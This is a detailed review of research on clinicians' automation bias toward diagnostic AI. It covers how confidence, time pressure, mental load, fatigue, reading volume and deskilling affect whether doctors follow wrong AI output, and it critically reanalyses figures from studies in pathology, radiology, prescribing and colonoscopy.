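AI output does not always make doctors more confident. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), a pilot study in which general practitioners assessed lesions with a fictitious AI, the doctors became more confident and more accurate when the case was clear and the AI was correct. When the case was uncertain or the AI was wrong, its output did not affect their confidence in the final decision. The clinicians in Ong's eye-disease study, by contrast, grew more confident even when they abandoned a correct answer, possibly because they used a conversational AI, which can give an argument for its answer. However, the tasks and the doctors also differed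 between the studies.

The doctors in the pilot study may have sensed that something was wrong without being able to say what. Even that would be useful, since it could lead them to refer the patient or ask a colleague. A fair test of whether AI damages confidence would therefore show readers both right and wrong output and compare how much their confidence rises after each. An average rise across all cases, as in Craiova and Munich, cannot show whether readers became more confident in their mistakes.

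### What radiologists say about disagreement

Radiologists often report that they don't defer to AI when it contradicts them. Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely with software for detecting bleeding inside the skull. Thirty-three said they trusted its output when it agreed with their own interpretation, but only two said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression.

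The survey counts people and the experiments count decisions, so the survey result doesn't mean that wrong output is almost harmless to anyone who had already formed a correct opinion. A dermatologist can honestly deny trusting the AI in a conflict and still follow it in one disagreement out of ten. The rate was similar in the experiment by Küper and colleagues, where readers changed their answer in 221 of the 1,953 readings (11%) in which one side was right and the other wrong.

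Only 21 of the 65 radiologists in the survey agreed that the software correctly identified most bleeds, and only 12 thought its false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable. Their distrust may reflect a poor opinion of this one program more than a general resistance to AI.

Other answers show that the software's output can influence people who don't trust it. Twenty of the 65 agreed that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their decisions, and 21 felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the software. Four admitted to examining a scan less thoroughly after the software had labelled it negative. The true number could be higher, because respondents had to notice and report a lapse in their own care.

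Trusting the AI only when it agrees with the reader is a poor policy, because the reader gains confidence from every agreement, even when both are wrong, and misses the corrections that make a second opinion useful.

### Protection or stubbornness

Whether confidence protects a reader depends on how well it tracks accuracy. In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, a reader and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, and the AI is right in 60 and the reader in 40. The table compares four readers who all keep their own answer when they feel confident and adopt the AI's when they don't. The first two each feel confident in 50 cases. The first is confident in 35 of the 40 cases they got right, and the second in only 20, the number expected if confidence were unrelated to accuracy.

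| Reader | Right answers given up | Wrong answers kept | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence tracks accuracy | 5 of 40 | 15 of 60 | 80 |
| Confidence unrelated to accuracy | 20 of 40 | 30 of 60 | 50 |
| Always confident | 0 of 40 | 60 of 60 | 40 |
| Never confident | 40 of 40 | 0 of 60 | 60 |

The always-confident reader has the lowest accuracy of the four, but would look ideal if judged only by resistance to wrong output, because their flip rate is zero. The reader whose confidence tracks accuracy gives up a few correct answers but is more accurate with the AI than either would be alone.

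The more confident dermatologists were also more accurate, and Küper and colleagues found no significant sign that they rejected more of the correct advice they needed. Martin's analysis of the chest X-ray research also gave some evidence that radiologists whose confidence more closely matched their accuracy gained more from AI.

Experience helped the dermatologists less than confidence did. The more experienced ones were much more confident, but years of practice did not correlate significantly with accuracy, either before or after the AI output. They also trusted the AI less, so they kept more of their right answers but accepted fewer corrections. These two effects seem to have roughly cancelled out. With AI, accuracy rose by 0.7 percentage points among dermatologists with up to five years' experience and by 1.1 points among the rest, a difference that was not significant.

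As a group, the dermatologists erred far more often by not adopting the AI's correct answer than by switching to its wrong one. In 1,245 readings they started with a wrong answer and did not adopt the AI's correct one, and in 82 they abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one. Their accuracy rose from about 64% to 65%, whereas copying the AI every time would have given 79%.

Copying the AI would also have meant accepting all its errors, and a count of right and wrong answers treats those errors as equal, even though a missed melanoma can kill a patient and removing a mole unnecessarily leaves a scar. Küper and colleagues also chose the AI's mistakes at random, so those mistakes were no more likely to fall on the lesions that dermatologists found difficult. If software in actual use tends to be wrong on the same images as its users, deferring to it when unsure would correct fewer of their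 mistakes and let more of its errors through.

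## Time pressure

A deadline might make any reader easier to mislead, whatever their experience or confidence. Pathologists in a study by Rosbach and colleagues relied slightly more on an AI's estimates when they worked under a ten-second countdown. They gave up correct judgements for wrong AI output exactly as often with the countdown as without it, but such cases were too few to rule out a substantial effect.

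### How a deadline could act

A deadline could leave a reader too little time to check the AI's answer. A reader with ten seconds may notice that the AI disagrees but have no time to look at the image again. The reader then treats right and wrong answers the same way and becomes worse at telling them apart.

A deadline can also weaken the reader's own estimate. A hurried reader takes in less of the image and makes larger errors, while the software is as accurate as before. Its answer is then worth more to that reader, who would be right to move further towards it. If the reader's errors and the AI's are independent and neither tends to be too high or too low, the weight of advice that gives the most accurate result on average is

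best weight = (reader's typical error)² / [(reader's typical error)² + (AI's typical error)²]

If the reader and the AI both typically err by 10 percentage points, the best weight for the reader to give the AI's estimate is 0.5. If hurry raises the reader's typical error to 12 points, the best weight rises to 144/244, or 0.59. A hurried reader who makes this adjustment will be more accurate overall than one who doesn't, but will move further in the wrong direction when the AI is badly wrong.

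### Pathologists under a countdown

Rosbach and colleagues asked 25 pathologists, two residents and one non-physician member of pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. More than half had over 15 years' experience. The participants first made their estimates without AI, then saw the same images two weeks later with the output of a real AI, which was very accurate on about half of them. In each round, ten images came with a countdown. The researchers varied which images were timed and whether the timed or untimed block came first.

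*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), a companion analysis of the same experiment, describes the countdown. The researchers chose ten seconds per image because that was the average time of the fastest person in a pilot test. After three-quarters of the time, the screen blurred the tissue and the AI's output. Participants could still enter an estimate, even after the countdown ended, so it limited their viewing time more than their thinking time.

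The table gives the main results. Errors are in percentage points, measured from the reference value for each image.

| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error, working alone | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Mean error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Mean reliance on the AI | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct judgements overturned by wrong AI output | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Mean error in those 19 cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |

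When participants worked alone, their errors were about 1.7 points larger under the countdown. This difference was significant only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.045), which checks only for a change in the expected direction. When they worked with AI, the countdown added half a point, which could easily be chance. The AI may have offset some of the harm from hurrying, but the test for this was far from significant (p = 0.46).

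Rosbach and colleagues measure reliance with a score from 0 to 1, which they use in place of the weight of advice. Reliance rose by 0.06 under the countdown (p = 0.017), with an implied 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.11.

An increase of that size could be sensible. If the AI's typical error was 13.6 points, the same as the unhurried participants', the formula gives a best weight on the AI's estimate of 0.50 without the countdown and 0.56 with it. If the AI's typical error was only 10 points, the best weight rises from 0.65 to 0.70. These figures are rough, because they use mean errors and assume the errors are independent, and because the reliance score is not quite a weight. Still, the pathologists may have relied more on the AI to allow for their poorer look at the tissue, rather than out of carelessness.

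### Hurried estimates can imitate reliance

Some of the increase may come from hurried guesses varying between rounds rather than from reliance on the AI. Participants estimated each image twice, two weeks apart, and apparently had the countdown on the same images in both rounds. Suppose 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, and the AI correctly estimates 40%. A hurried pathologist guesses 20% the first time and 38% the second time, ignoring the AI. The pathologist's estimate has moved 18 points and is now 2 points from the AI's, so the reliance score is 18 / (18 + 2), or 0.9.

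Hurried first estimates tend to be further from the truth, so second estimates are more likely to be closer to it by chance. When the AI is roughly right, this looks like movement towards the AI.

The same problem affects a model in which Rosbach and colleagues predicted each assisted estimate from the participant's first estimate and the AI's. The weight on the AI's estimate was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it, while the weight on the first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Less consistent first estimates would produce this pattern even if the AI had no more influence, because they predict the same person's estimate two weeks later less accurately. A group that read the images twice without AI, under the same countdown, would have shown how much of the shift inconsistency alone could explain.

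Participants seemed able to tell good advice from bad. They gave the AI's answer a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Some of this gap could come from second estimates landing closer to the truth by chance. Rosbach and colleagues did not report the two weights separately for timed and untimed images. That comparison would help show which effect the deadline had, because the gap should be smaller under the countdown if hurry mainly reduces checking.

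### The same number of flips, but larger errors

To count overturned judgements, the researchers used the 25% threshold required for one kind of DNA sequencing. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and shorter report of the experiment, reports that participants switched sides of that threshold to agree with the AI in only 67 of the 560 assisted readings. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 of these readings and overturned a correct judgement in 38. The AI made estimates more accurate on average, but these switches did slightly more harm than good.

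The 38 harmful switches were split evenly between timed and untimed readings, but the mean error was 8.4 points larger in the timed readings. This is possible because a switch depends only on which side of the threshold an estimate falls, not on how far from the threshold it is. Suppose a sample contains 40% tumour cells, a pathologist first estimates 36%, and the AI estimates 10%. If the pathologist gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5, the final estimate is 23%, which is a harmful switch with an error of 17 points. With a weight of 0.8, the final estimate is about 15%, which still counts as one switch but has an error of about 25 points.

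For this sequencing test, both answers lead to the same wrong conclusion, that the sample has too few tumour cells. The larger error could matter more for other tests, because their thresholds differ and a less accurate estimate is more likely to fall on the wrong side of one.

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but no more frequent. There are too few cases to establish either. The 8.4-point difference in severity has a rough 95% confidence interval from −4 to 21, based on the published standard deviations. This interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the cases as independent although the same people and images could appear more than once. The difference could be explained entirely by four of the 19 timed flips happening on images where following the AI meant an error of 50 points instead of 10. Reliance in the harmful switches was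 also higher under the countdown, at 0.65 compared with 0.58, but this could easily be due to chance.

The equal counts are also inconclusive, because 19 flips in each condition are consistent with the countdown nearly doubling or nearly halving how often they occurred.

A flip was possible only when the participant's first answer was correct and the AI was wrong, which rules out many of the 280 readings in each condition. If a countdown makes first answers less accurate, it leaves fewer correct ones to overturn. For example, if flips were possible in 80 untimed readings and 65 timed ones, the flip rates would be 24% and 29%. The published results don't give the real numbers, so the equal counts of flips don't show that the flip rates were equal.

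### Experience and confidence in the same experiment

Rosbach and colleagues also modelled how reliance varied with experience and confidence. They grouped participants into four experience bands (under 5 years, 5 to 10, 10 to 15, and over 15) and asked them to rate their confidence from 1 to 5 after every estimate.

| Change | Effect on reliance | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One band more experience | −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.02 |
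| One point more confidence when working alone | −0.03 (p = 0.050) | −0.07 to 0.00 |
| One point more confidence when working with AI | +0.08 | 0.04 to 0.12 |

Moving up one band of experience lowered reliance by about as much as the countdown raised it. The model predicts a difference of 0.18 between the lowest band and the highest. But only two participants had less than five years' experience and only three had ten to 15, so the estimate depends mostly on comparing eight people in the second band with 15 in the top one. The model did not include the countdown, so it cannot show whether time pressure affects inexperienced readers more than experienced ones, which would matter when deciding who should read under time pressure.

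The result for confidence when working alone is borderline, but it agrees with the experiments on skin lesions and mammograms in which unsure readers changed their answers more often. Confidence when working with AI is harder to interpret because participants reported it after seeing the advice and giving their final estimate. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that feeling more confident may lead people to depend on the AI more. But the correlation also fits the reverse explanation, in which pathologists first adopt the AI's figure and then feel confident because two opinions agree.

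The same difficulty affects the companion analysis's countdown result. Mean confidence in the assisted estimates was almost the same without the countdown (3.65) as with it (3.63). The pathologists may still have noticed that hurrying had made their own judgement worse, since the AI's answer could have restored any confidence they had lost.

### When the reader and the AI make the same mistake

The companion analysis by Rosbach and colleagues concerns confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information more readily when it agrees with one's existing beliefs. A pathologist who has overestimated the tumour cells may accept an AI estimate that is also too high because it seems to confirm their own.

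Rosbach and colleagues analysed 216 readings in which the first estimate, the AI's estimate and the final estimate were all wrong in the same direction, and the final one was off by more than five points. They compared how far participants' first and final estimates were from the AI's. For each point of initial distance, about 0.61 points remained, so someone who started 20 points away ended about 12 points away. The figure was 0.65 without the countdown and 0.56 with it. The researchers had expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias, but they interpret the lower figure as a sign that time pressure weakened it.

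More simply, the drop from 0.65 to 0.56 could be the same increase in reliance expressed differently. A reader who always moves 35% of the way to the AI's estimate keeps 65% of the initial distance, whether or not the AI seems to confirm anything. If that reader moves 44% of the way under a countdown, 56% remains. Given the published standard errors, the drop is also small enough to be chance.

A fixed weight could produce the overall link, so Rosbach and colleagues also compared advice that was close to a wrong first estimate with advice that was further away. Participants gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.60 when it was within 15 points of their own and wrong in the same direction, and 0.43 when it was more than 15 points away. This is better evidence of confirmation bias, though the first weight is imprecise because it comes from only 78 readings. The researchers did not repeat this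 comparison with and without the countdown, so we don't know whether time pressure affects confirmation bias.

### What a deadline cuts short

Research outside medicine has found both more and less reliance on automated aids under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues cite *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008), by Rice and others, as finding more reliance, and *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (2020), by Rieger and Manzey, as finding less. The second paper reports two luggage-screening experiments that compared people working alone with people using a highly reliable or a less reliable aid. Its abstract is mainly about performance. Time pressure did not improve performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. The aid reduced the harm from time pressure only when its advice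 came after the person's own assessment.

The aid's reliability also matters, since relying on it more should help only if it is better than the person. Another luggage experiment, *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, used a moderately reliable aid and found no benefit from combining it with time pressure.

Some of the disagreement may come from when people see the advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) summarises two experiments with participants who were not experts in the task. In one, by Rastogi and others, an AI prediction appeared at the start, and people with less time were less likely to move far enough away from wrong predictions. In the other, by Cao and others, people decided before seeing the AI's recommendation, and those with less time were less likely to change their decision. In both experiments, hurried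 people stayed closer to whichever answer came first. Rosbach's pathologists saw the AI's estimate alongside the tissue, so a hurried participant could start from the AI's figure.

A time limit on viewing may have a different effect from a time limit on the final decision. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed pairs of faces to 129 members of the public for two, five or ten seconds. Participants judged whether the two photographs showed the same person, saw the answer of a simulated face-recognition system, and could then change their decision with no time limit. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

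The first column of results below is calculated from the published averages. The last column shows the percentage fall in accuracy when the system was wrong, which is a fair estimate of the flip rate because there were only two possible answers.

| Viewing time | Right at first | Right after seeing the system's answer | Decisions changed | Estimated flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% | 44% |
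| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% | 45% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% | 31% |

The faces disappeared before the system's answer came up, so nobody could check the answer against the photographs. A shorter viewing time could therefore only affect decisions by weakening people's first judgement or their memory of the faces. People who had two seconds to look changed their decisions more often than people who had ten, but they were also wrong more often at first and so disagreed more often with a mostly accurate system. At all three viewing times, the number of changes was a little under half the number of wrong first answers. Having less time seems to have led to more disagreements without making people much more likely to change their decision in each one.

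Hurried participants appeared easier to mislead, based on the estimated flip rates, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.29). The system made only two errors at each speed, so this was a weak test. Confidence made a clearer difference. When the system was wrong, participants switched to its answer in 33% of the trials where their first answer was a guess and in 6.7% of those where they had been definite.

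### Decisions in a simulated emergency

Mastrianni and colleagues tested clinicians on a task in which deadlines are normal. The 35 surgeons, physicians and other practitioners watched 12 simulated cases of injured children and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A voice reported the findings for about a minute and a half, and the clinicians then had another 30 seconds. In half of the cases, a simulated AI gave recommendations when the voice stopped. Three of the 12 recommendations each clinician received were wrong, all on borderline decisions.

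In 31 of the 102 decisions with a wrong recommendation, the clinician had answered and moved on before it appeared. In another 31, the clinician had already chosen the right answer when the wrong recommendation appeared, and switched in only two of these (about 6%). When the recommendation was right and the clinician had first answered wrongly, 15 of 66 switched to the right answer (23%).

Every clinician worked under time pressure, so the experiment cannot show whether more time would have changed these rates. It does show that a deadline can limit the influence of AI if the advice arrives late. About a third of all decisions with a recommendation ended before the clinician could have seen it, so in those cases the AI could neither mislead nor correct anyone.

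Some clinicians had not yet answered when a wrong recommendation appeared, so they had no decision of their own to defend. Six of the twelve first answers given in this situation were wrong, but twelve is too few to compare with the other answers. One surgical resident described why the situation might be hard for a junior doctor, saying that in real time they might be more afraid to go against the AI because they would assume it had learned from the best standard.

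### A countdown is not a worklist

Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists' deadlines usually come from the number of specimens waiting, not from a time limit on each one. Ten seconds is not in itself an absurd limit for reading an image, since radiologists in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* averaged 13 seconds per examination with AI. But a countdown allows the same time for every case, whereas someone with a long list can spend less time on easy cases and more on hard ones.

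A reader with 100 slides and one hour has 36 seconds per slide on average. Spending 20 seconds on each of 80 easy slides leaves 100 seconds for each of the other 20. This should protect the reader on cases that look difficult, but not on cases that look easy because the AI is confidently wrong. A reader who uses the AI's output to choose which slides to hurry through would spend the least time on those errors. A countdown on every image cannot reproduce this behavior, because the reader cannot choose where to spend the time.

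The consequences of running late also differ. Participants in the pathology experiment could overrun without penalty, and each timed block allowed only 75 seconds of clear viewing in total. In a hospital, time spent checking one AI output delays the next patient's result, so the reader has a reason to accept plausible answers even when no single case has a deadline.

A test of software for detecting stomach cancer came closer to a real worklist. *Clinically applicable histopathological diagnosis system for gastric cancer detection using deep learning* gave pathology trainees one hour to diagnose 100 slides, with or without AI. The researchers chose the limit after two colleagues, working as fast as they could, took 40 and 52 minutes. The trainees could divide the hour as they liked. After a three-hour break, they switched groups and took an untimed test. Any difference between a trainee's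 two sessions could therefore come from the deadline, the change of method, practice or the time of day. To isolate the effect of the deadline, researchers would need to assign the time limit at random and keep the method the same.

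## Fatigue, mental load and reading volume

The countdown in the pathology experiment limited the time for each image, but clinicians more often feel pressure from their whole workload. *Radiologist burnout* (Parikh and Lexa, 2026) defines a radiologist's workload as the product of the number, size and complexity of examinations per unit of time. Each of these factors could affect deference to AI differently.

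Fatigue is tiredness that builds up during a shift or a night on call. Mental load is how much a task demands of attention and memory, and it can be high even in the first case of the morning. Reading volume is the number of cases a reader interprets. Its effect may depend on the period over which it is counted, because reading several thousand mammograms in a year builds skill but reading two hundred in a day may cause fatigue.

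The evidence on workload is mostly indirect. No published experiment appears to have varied fatigue or reading volume and measured how readers responded to wrong diagnostic AI output. One experiment varied mental load, but it tested medical students with prescribing alerts.

### Mental load and prescribing alerts

A heavy mental load plausibly increases deference to AI. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) cites studies linking cognitive overload to errors and to default thinking in place of conscious analysis. When software has already supplied an answer, the easiest default is to accept it.

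The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues tested this. In six of the nine scenarios, students prescribed three drugs and had six pieces of information to consider. In the other three, they prescribed eight drugs and had 17 pieces of information to consider. In three of the shorter scenarios, a dose calculation interrupted students while they were reading about a drug, and they had to remember three pieces of information to solve it.

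The table compares how often students made each error without alerts and with wrong advice. That advice failed to flag the dangerous drug and wrongly flagged a safe one.

| Scenario | Missed dangerous drug, no alerts | Missed dangerous drug, wrong advice | Withheld safe drug, no alerts | Withheld safe drug, wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three drugs | 45.8% | 79.2% | 3.3% | 69.2% |
| Three drugs, interrupted | 54.8% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 59.5% |
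| Eight drugs | 48.3% | 75.0% | 12.5% | 64.2% |

Neither the longer scenarios nor the interruptions made students significantly more likely to follow wrong advice. If anything, wrong advice misled students less in the longer scenarios. Judging by the fall in correct decisions, it led them to miss about 62% of the dangerous drugs they would otherwise have caught in the short scenarios and about 52% in the long ones.

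This does not rule out an effect of mental load. Lyell and colleagues suggest that the two levels of complexity may have been too similar, since at both levels students missed almost half of the dangerous drugs when they had no alerts. The interruptions were also mild, because the half-completed order stayed on the screen, so students could see where to resume.

Earlier experiments that Lyell and colleagues discuss gave mixed results on task complexity. When Goddard tested general practitioners on prescribing decisions, harder cases made them less accurate when they had no advice but did not affect how often they followed wrong advice. Bailey and Scerbo found that people monitoring an automated system did worse when the task was more complex. Participants watched gauges with marked danger zones in the easier version and compared raw numbers with memorised limits in the harder one. Because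 they had to notice a failure without any prompt, the experiment may be a better guide to omission errors than to commission errors.

### Less load among students who made errors

A second analysis of the prescribing experiment, published in 2018, tested whether high mental load caused the errors. Students who missed dangerous drugs had experienced significantly less mental load than students who made no errors. The students did find the eight-drug scenarios significantly more demanding than the three-drug ones.

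These results fit together if checking is hard work. A student who looks up each drug and compares it with the patient's history has a heavier mental load than one who waits for an alert, so the load a person experiences depends partly on how much of the task they choose to do. A low load score may mean that they left the work to the software, and it does not show that an easier task would cause more errors.

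The third analysis, *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), used the system's logs to measure how much students checked the on-screen drug reference, which contained enough information to expose every error. Students who missed the dangerous drug spent 24.7% of their time in the reference, compared with 28.4% for those who caught it. Students who followed the false alert spent 23.6%, compared with 29.7% for those who did not make an error.

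The logs also show that students spent less time reading about each drug in the longer scenarios. The median time rose from 2 minutes 45 seconds for three drugs to 5 minutes 25 seconds for eight, while the share spent in the reference fell from 33.6% to 19.5%. That works out to roughly 18 seconds of reading per drug in the short scenarios and eight seconds in the long ones. Yet students were about as likely to open the page on the drug that mattered in both, which may be why the longer scenarios did so little harm.

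Even among students who opened the page that contradicted a false alert, 45.9% withheld the safe drug. Students who check more may also know more about drugs, so it is unclear from the logs whether more checking would have prevented the errors. All three papers analyse the same 120 students, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

### Tired readers

The review *Fatigue in radiology* finds good evidence that tiredness affects error rates across medicine, including radiology, but much less research on how to prevent those errors. The largest study, a randomised trial that changed the order of cases in breast screening, found no benefit.

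Tired readers, like hurried ones, may make fewer correct judgements for the AI to overturn, but that does not show whether they defer to it more. A tired reader might accept the AI's answer to avoid looking at the image again, or might not notice the AI's output.

A test of whether AI keeps readers' accuracy steady through the day can miss that they follow its wrong output far more often in the evening than in the morning. In the example below, the AI answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 90% of cases. The same reader works alone and with the AI, in the morning and in the evening. When working alone, the reader is equally accurate on the cases the AI gets right and the cases it gets wrong.

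| | Morning | Evening |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 85% | 75% |
| Share of disagreements in which the reader adopts the AI's answer | 30% | 75% |
| Accuracy with AI when it is right | 89.5% | 93.8% |
| Accuracy with AI when it is wrong | 59.5% | 18.8% |
| Overall accuracy with AI | 86.5% | 86.3% |

Without AI, the reader's accuracy falls by ten percentage points during the day. With AI, it barely changes, even though the reader's flip rate rises from 30% to 75% and the evening patients whose cases the AI gets wrong are much worse off. As in the earlier example of the novice and the expert, average accuracy doesn't show this harm, so the software seems to have cancelled out the fatigue.

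A proper test would show readers the same mix of right and wrong AI output when they are rested and when they are tired, and record their answers before and after they see it. It would also have to assign the time of day at random, because difficult or urgent cases may be more common at certain hours.

AI could also change how tired readers are. Parikh and Lexa describe two large Chinese surveys of burnout, which is exhaustion, cynicism and reduced effectiveness caused by long-term stress at work. In one survey of 6,726 radiologists, burnout was slightly more common among those who used AI (40.9%) than among those who didn't (38.6%), and those who used AI and had a high workload had an additional risk. In the other, radiologists who had used AI for longer reported less burnout. Neither survey can show what caused the difference, and burnout differs from tiredness at the end of a shift.

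Parikh and Lexa also describe a more direct way that a heavy workload can encourage radiologists to agree with AI. Some radiologists who overrule a false positive now explain why in their report, which slows them down. Agreeing with the AI requires no explanation, so a radiologist with a long worklist has a reason to accept a doubtful finding even when they aren't tired.

### Cases per day and per year

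Reading a routine screening mammography examination in Norway usually takes 30 to 60 seconds, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026). In the national programme's records for 2024, the median reading took 25 seconds and the mean was 41 seconds, excluding readings of more than ten minutes.

That pace doesn't necessarily mean long hours. The programme's 95 radiologists examined 247,118 women's mammograms, with two radiologists reading each one. That is about 5,200 readings per radiologist in a year, or about 87 hours at a minute each. Screen-reading made up only about 9% of the total workload at the breast centres, so a radiologist could read many mammograms in a year without ever spending a whole day on them, and the annual total doesn't measure fatigue.

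Volume also varied greatly between centres, from about 4,100 to 15,900 readings a year per radiologist position. Screening found cancer in 0.63% of women, so a radiologist at the low end would read about 26 of these cancers a year and one at the high end about 100. This difference could affect both skill and confidence, but Hovda and colleagues measured time, not accuracy, and were estimating the savings from replacing one of the two radiologists with AI.

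No study appears to have linked annual reading volume to how readers respond to wrong AI output. The closest evidence concerns the total number of colonoscopies a doctor has done. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. Two trials of the same AI system classed endoscopists as experienced if they had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies.

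In the Danish trial of 795 patients, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 59.9% of patients when using AI, compared with 47.3% without it. The increase among less experienced endoscopists was not statistically significant. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in Norway, in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. AI raised the share of examinations in which inexperienced endoscopists found a growth of at least 5 mm from 31.9% to 39.5%. The experienced group's share went from 28.3% to 26.7%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

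The Danish result may not reflect experience. Detection rose by 12.5 percentage points across all endoscopists, almost the same as the experienced group's 12.6. Unless the mix of endoscopists differed between the trial's two arms, the less experienced ones must also have gained roughly 12 points, but they probably saw too few patients for the gain to reach statistical significance. Both trials measured the overall benefit of AI, so neither shows who was better at dismissing false marks or finding growths the software missed.

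### Long runs of correct output

Reading many cases with good software could also lead to complacency, the tendency to check an automated system less because it has usually been right. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, which draws on a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, explains that complacency does no harm while the technology is correct, but can lead people to decide without examining all the evidence. People may also put less effort into a task when a machine is doing it too. Lyell and colleagues cite research in which highly accurate automation made automation bias more common.

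Complacency may be hard to avoid in screening because cancer is rare. Software that never marked anything would be right for about 99% of the women in the Norwegian programme. A radiologist could see hundreds of correct results in a row from software that was useless at finding cancer.

Suppose instead that the software is good and misses only one in ten of the cancers that screening would otherwise find. The average Norwegian radiologist, who sees about 33 such cancers a year, would encounter one of these misses roughly every 1,600 readings, or about three times a year. Searching every unmarked mammogram as carefully as before would take around 26 hours of reading for each extra cancer found. That may well be worth it for the patients, but the radiologist gets very little reward for the effort and may never learn of a cancer that both they and the software missed.

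Reading more mammograms each year could therefore make a radiologist better at interpreting them without making them much better at catching the software's mistakes. It might even make them less likely to look for those mistakes, which is one possible reason the radiologists in the pulmonary embolism study rejected fewer of the AI's positive findings over time.

Most reader studies cannot reproduce such long runs. In the Cologne mammography experiment, the errors began after only ten correct suggestions. The prescribing experiment did not test long runs either, but its students, who were new to the software, checked less when they had its help. They spent 34% of their time in the drug reference when they had no alerts, 26.6% when the alerts were wrong and 18.2% when they were right.

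Lyell and colleagues report that attempts to reduce automation bias have had little success. Researchers have tried teaching people about it, prompting them to check, and deliberately exposing them to automation failures.

### Whether routine AI use erodes skill

If people check less when software is helping them, the habit might carry over to cases they read alone. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a change at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

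The 19 endoscopists had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before their centres introduced AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% (145 of 648). The difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. In The Hospitalist, the researchers said they had expected experienced clinicians to be less affected.

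The software was off in every examination compared, so the study did not test deference. It is still relevant because accuracy under wrong output depends on unaided accuracy as well as on the flip rate. The drop from 28.4% to 22.4% means that endoscopists found an adenoma in about a fifth fewer patients. Suppose a reader who would have found 80% of a set of growths alone now finds 63%. If their flip rate stays at 30%, their accuracy when the software misses those growths falls from 56% to 44%, even though they are no more deferential than before.

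The study was observational, however, and the number of examinations rose over the same period, from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argues that this heavier workload could have lowered detection by leaving doctors more tired or with less time. He also doubts that clinicians with 27 years' experience would lose their skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead.

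The increase in examinations may overstate the change in workload. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to Poland suspending its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists. The study counted only diagnostic examinations, so some of the additional ones may have replaced screening work. The researchers had no data on how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped show whether they were rushing.

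The suspension could also have affected the results by changing which patients came. Those in the second period were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The adjustment for age only separated patients under 60 from the rest, so it may not have accounted for all of this difference.

The fall also varied greatly between centres. The figures for the second period below come from subtracting each centre's earlier results from its published totals.

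| Centre | Before AI | After AI, software off | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) | −3.8 |

The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean could explain this. Without Centre 3, the overall drop would be about 4.5 points, with a rough 95% confidence interval from a fall of 9.5 to a rise of 0.6.

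The detection rate on days with AI is also hard to explain by a loss of unaided skill alone. Endoscopists found an adenoma in 25.3% of those patients, a higher rate than on days without AI but lower than before the software arrived. In an earlier randomised trial, the same software had raised detection by about 20%. A change that affected every examination in the second period, such as a different mix of patients or a busier schedule, would lower detection both with and without AI. So would a loss of skill large enough to outweigh the software's help.

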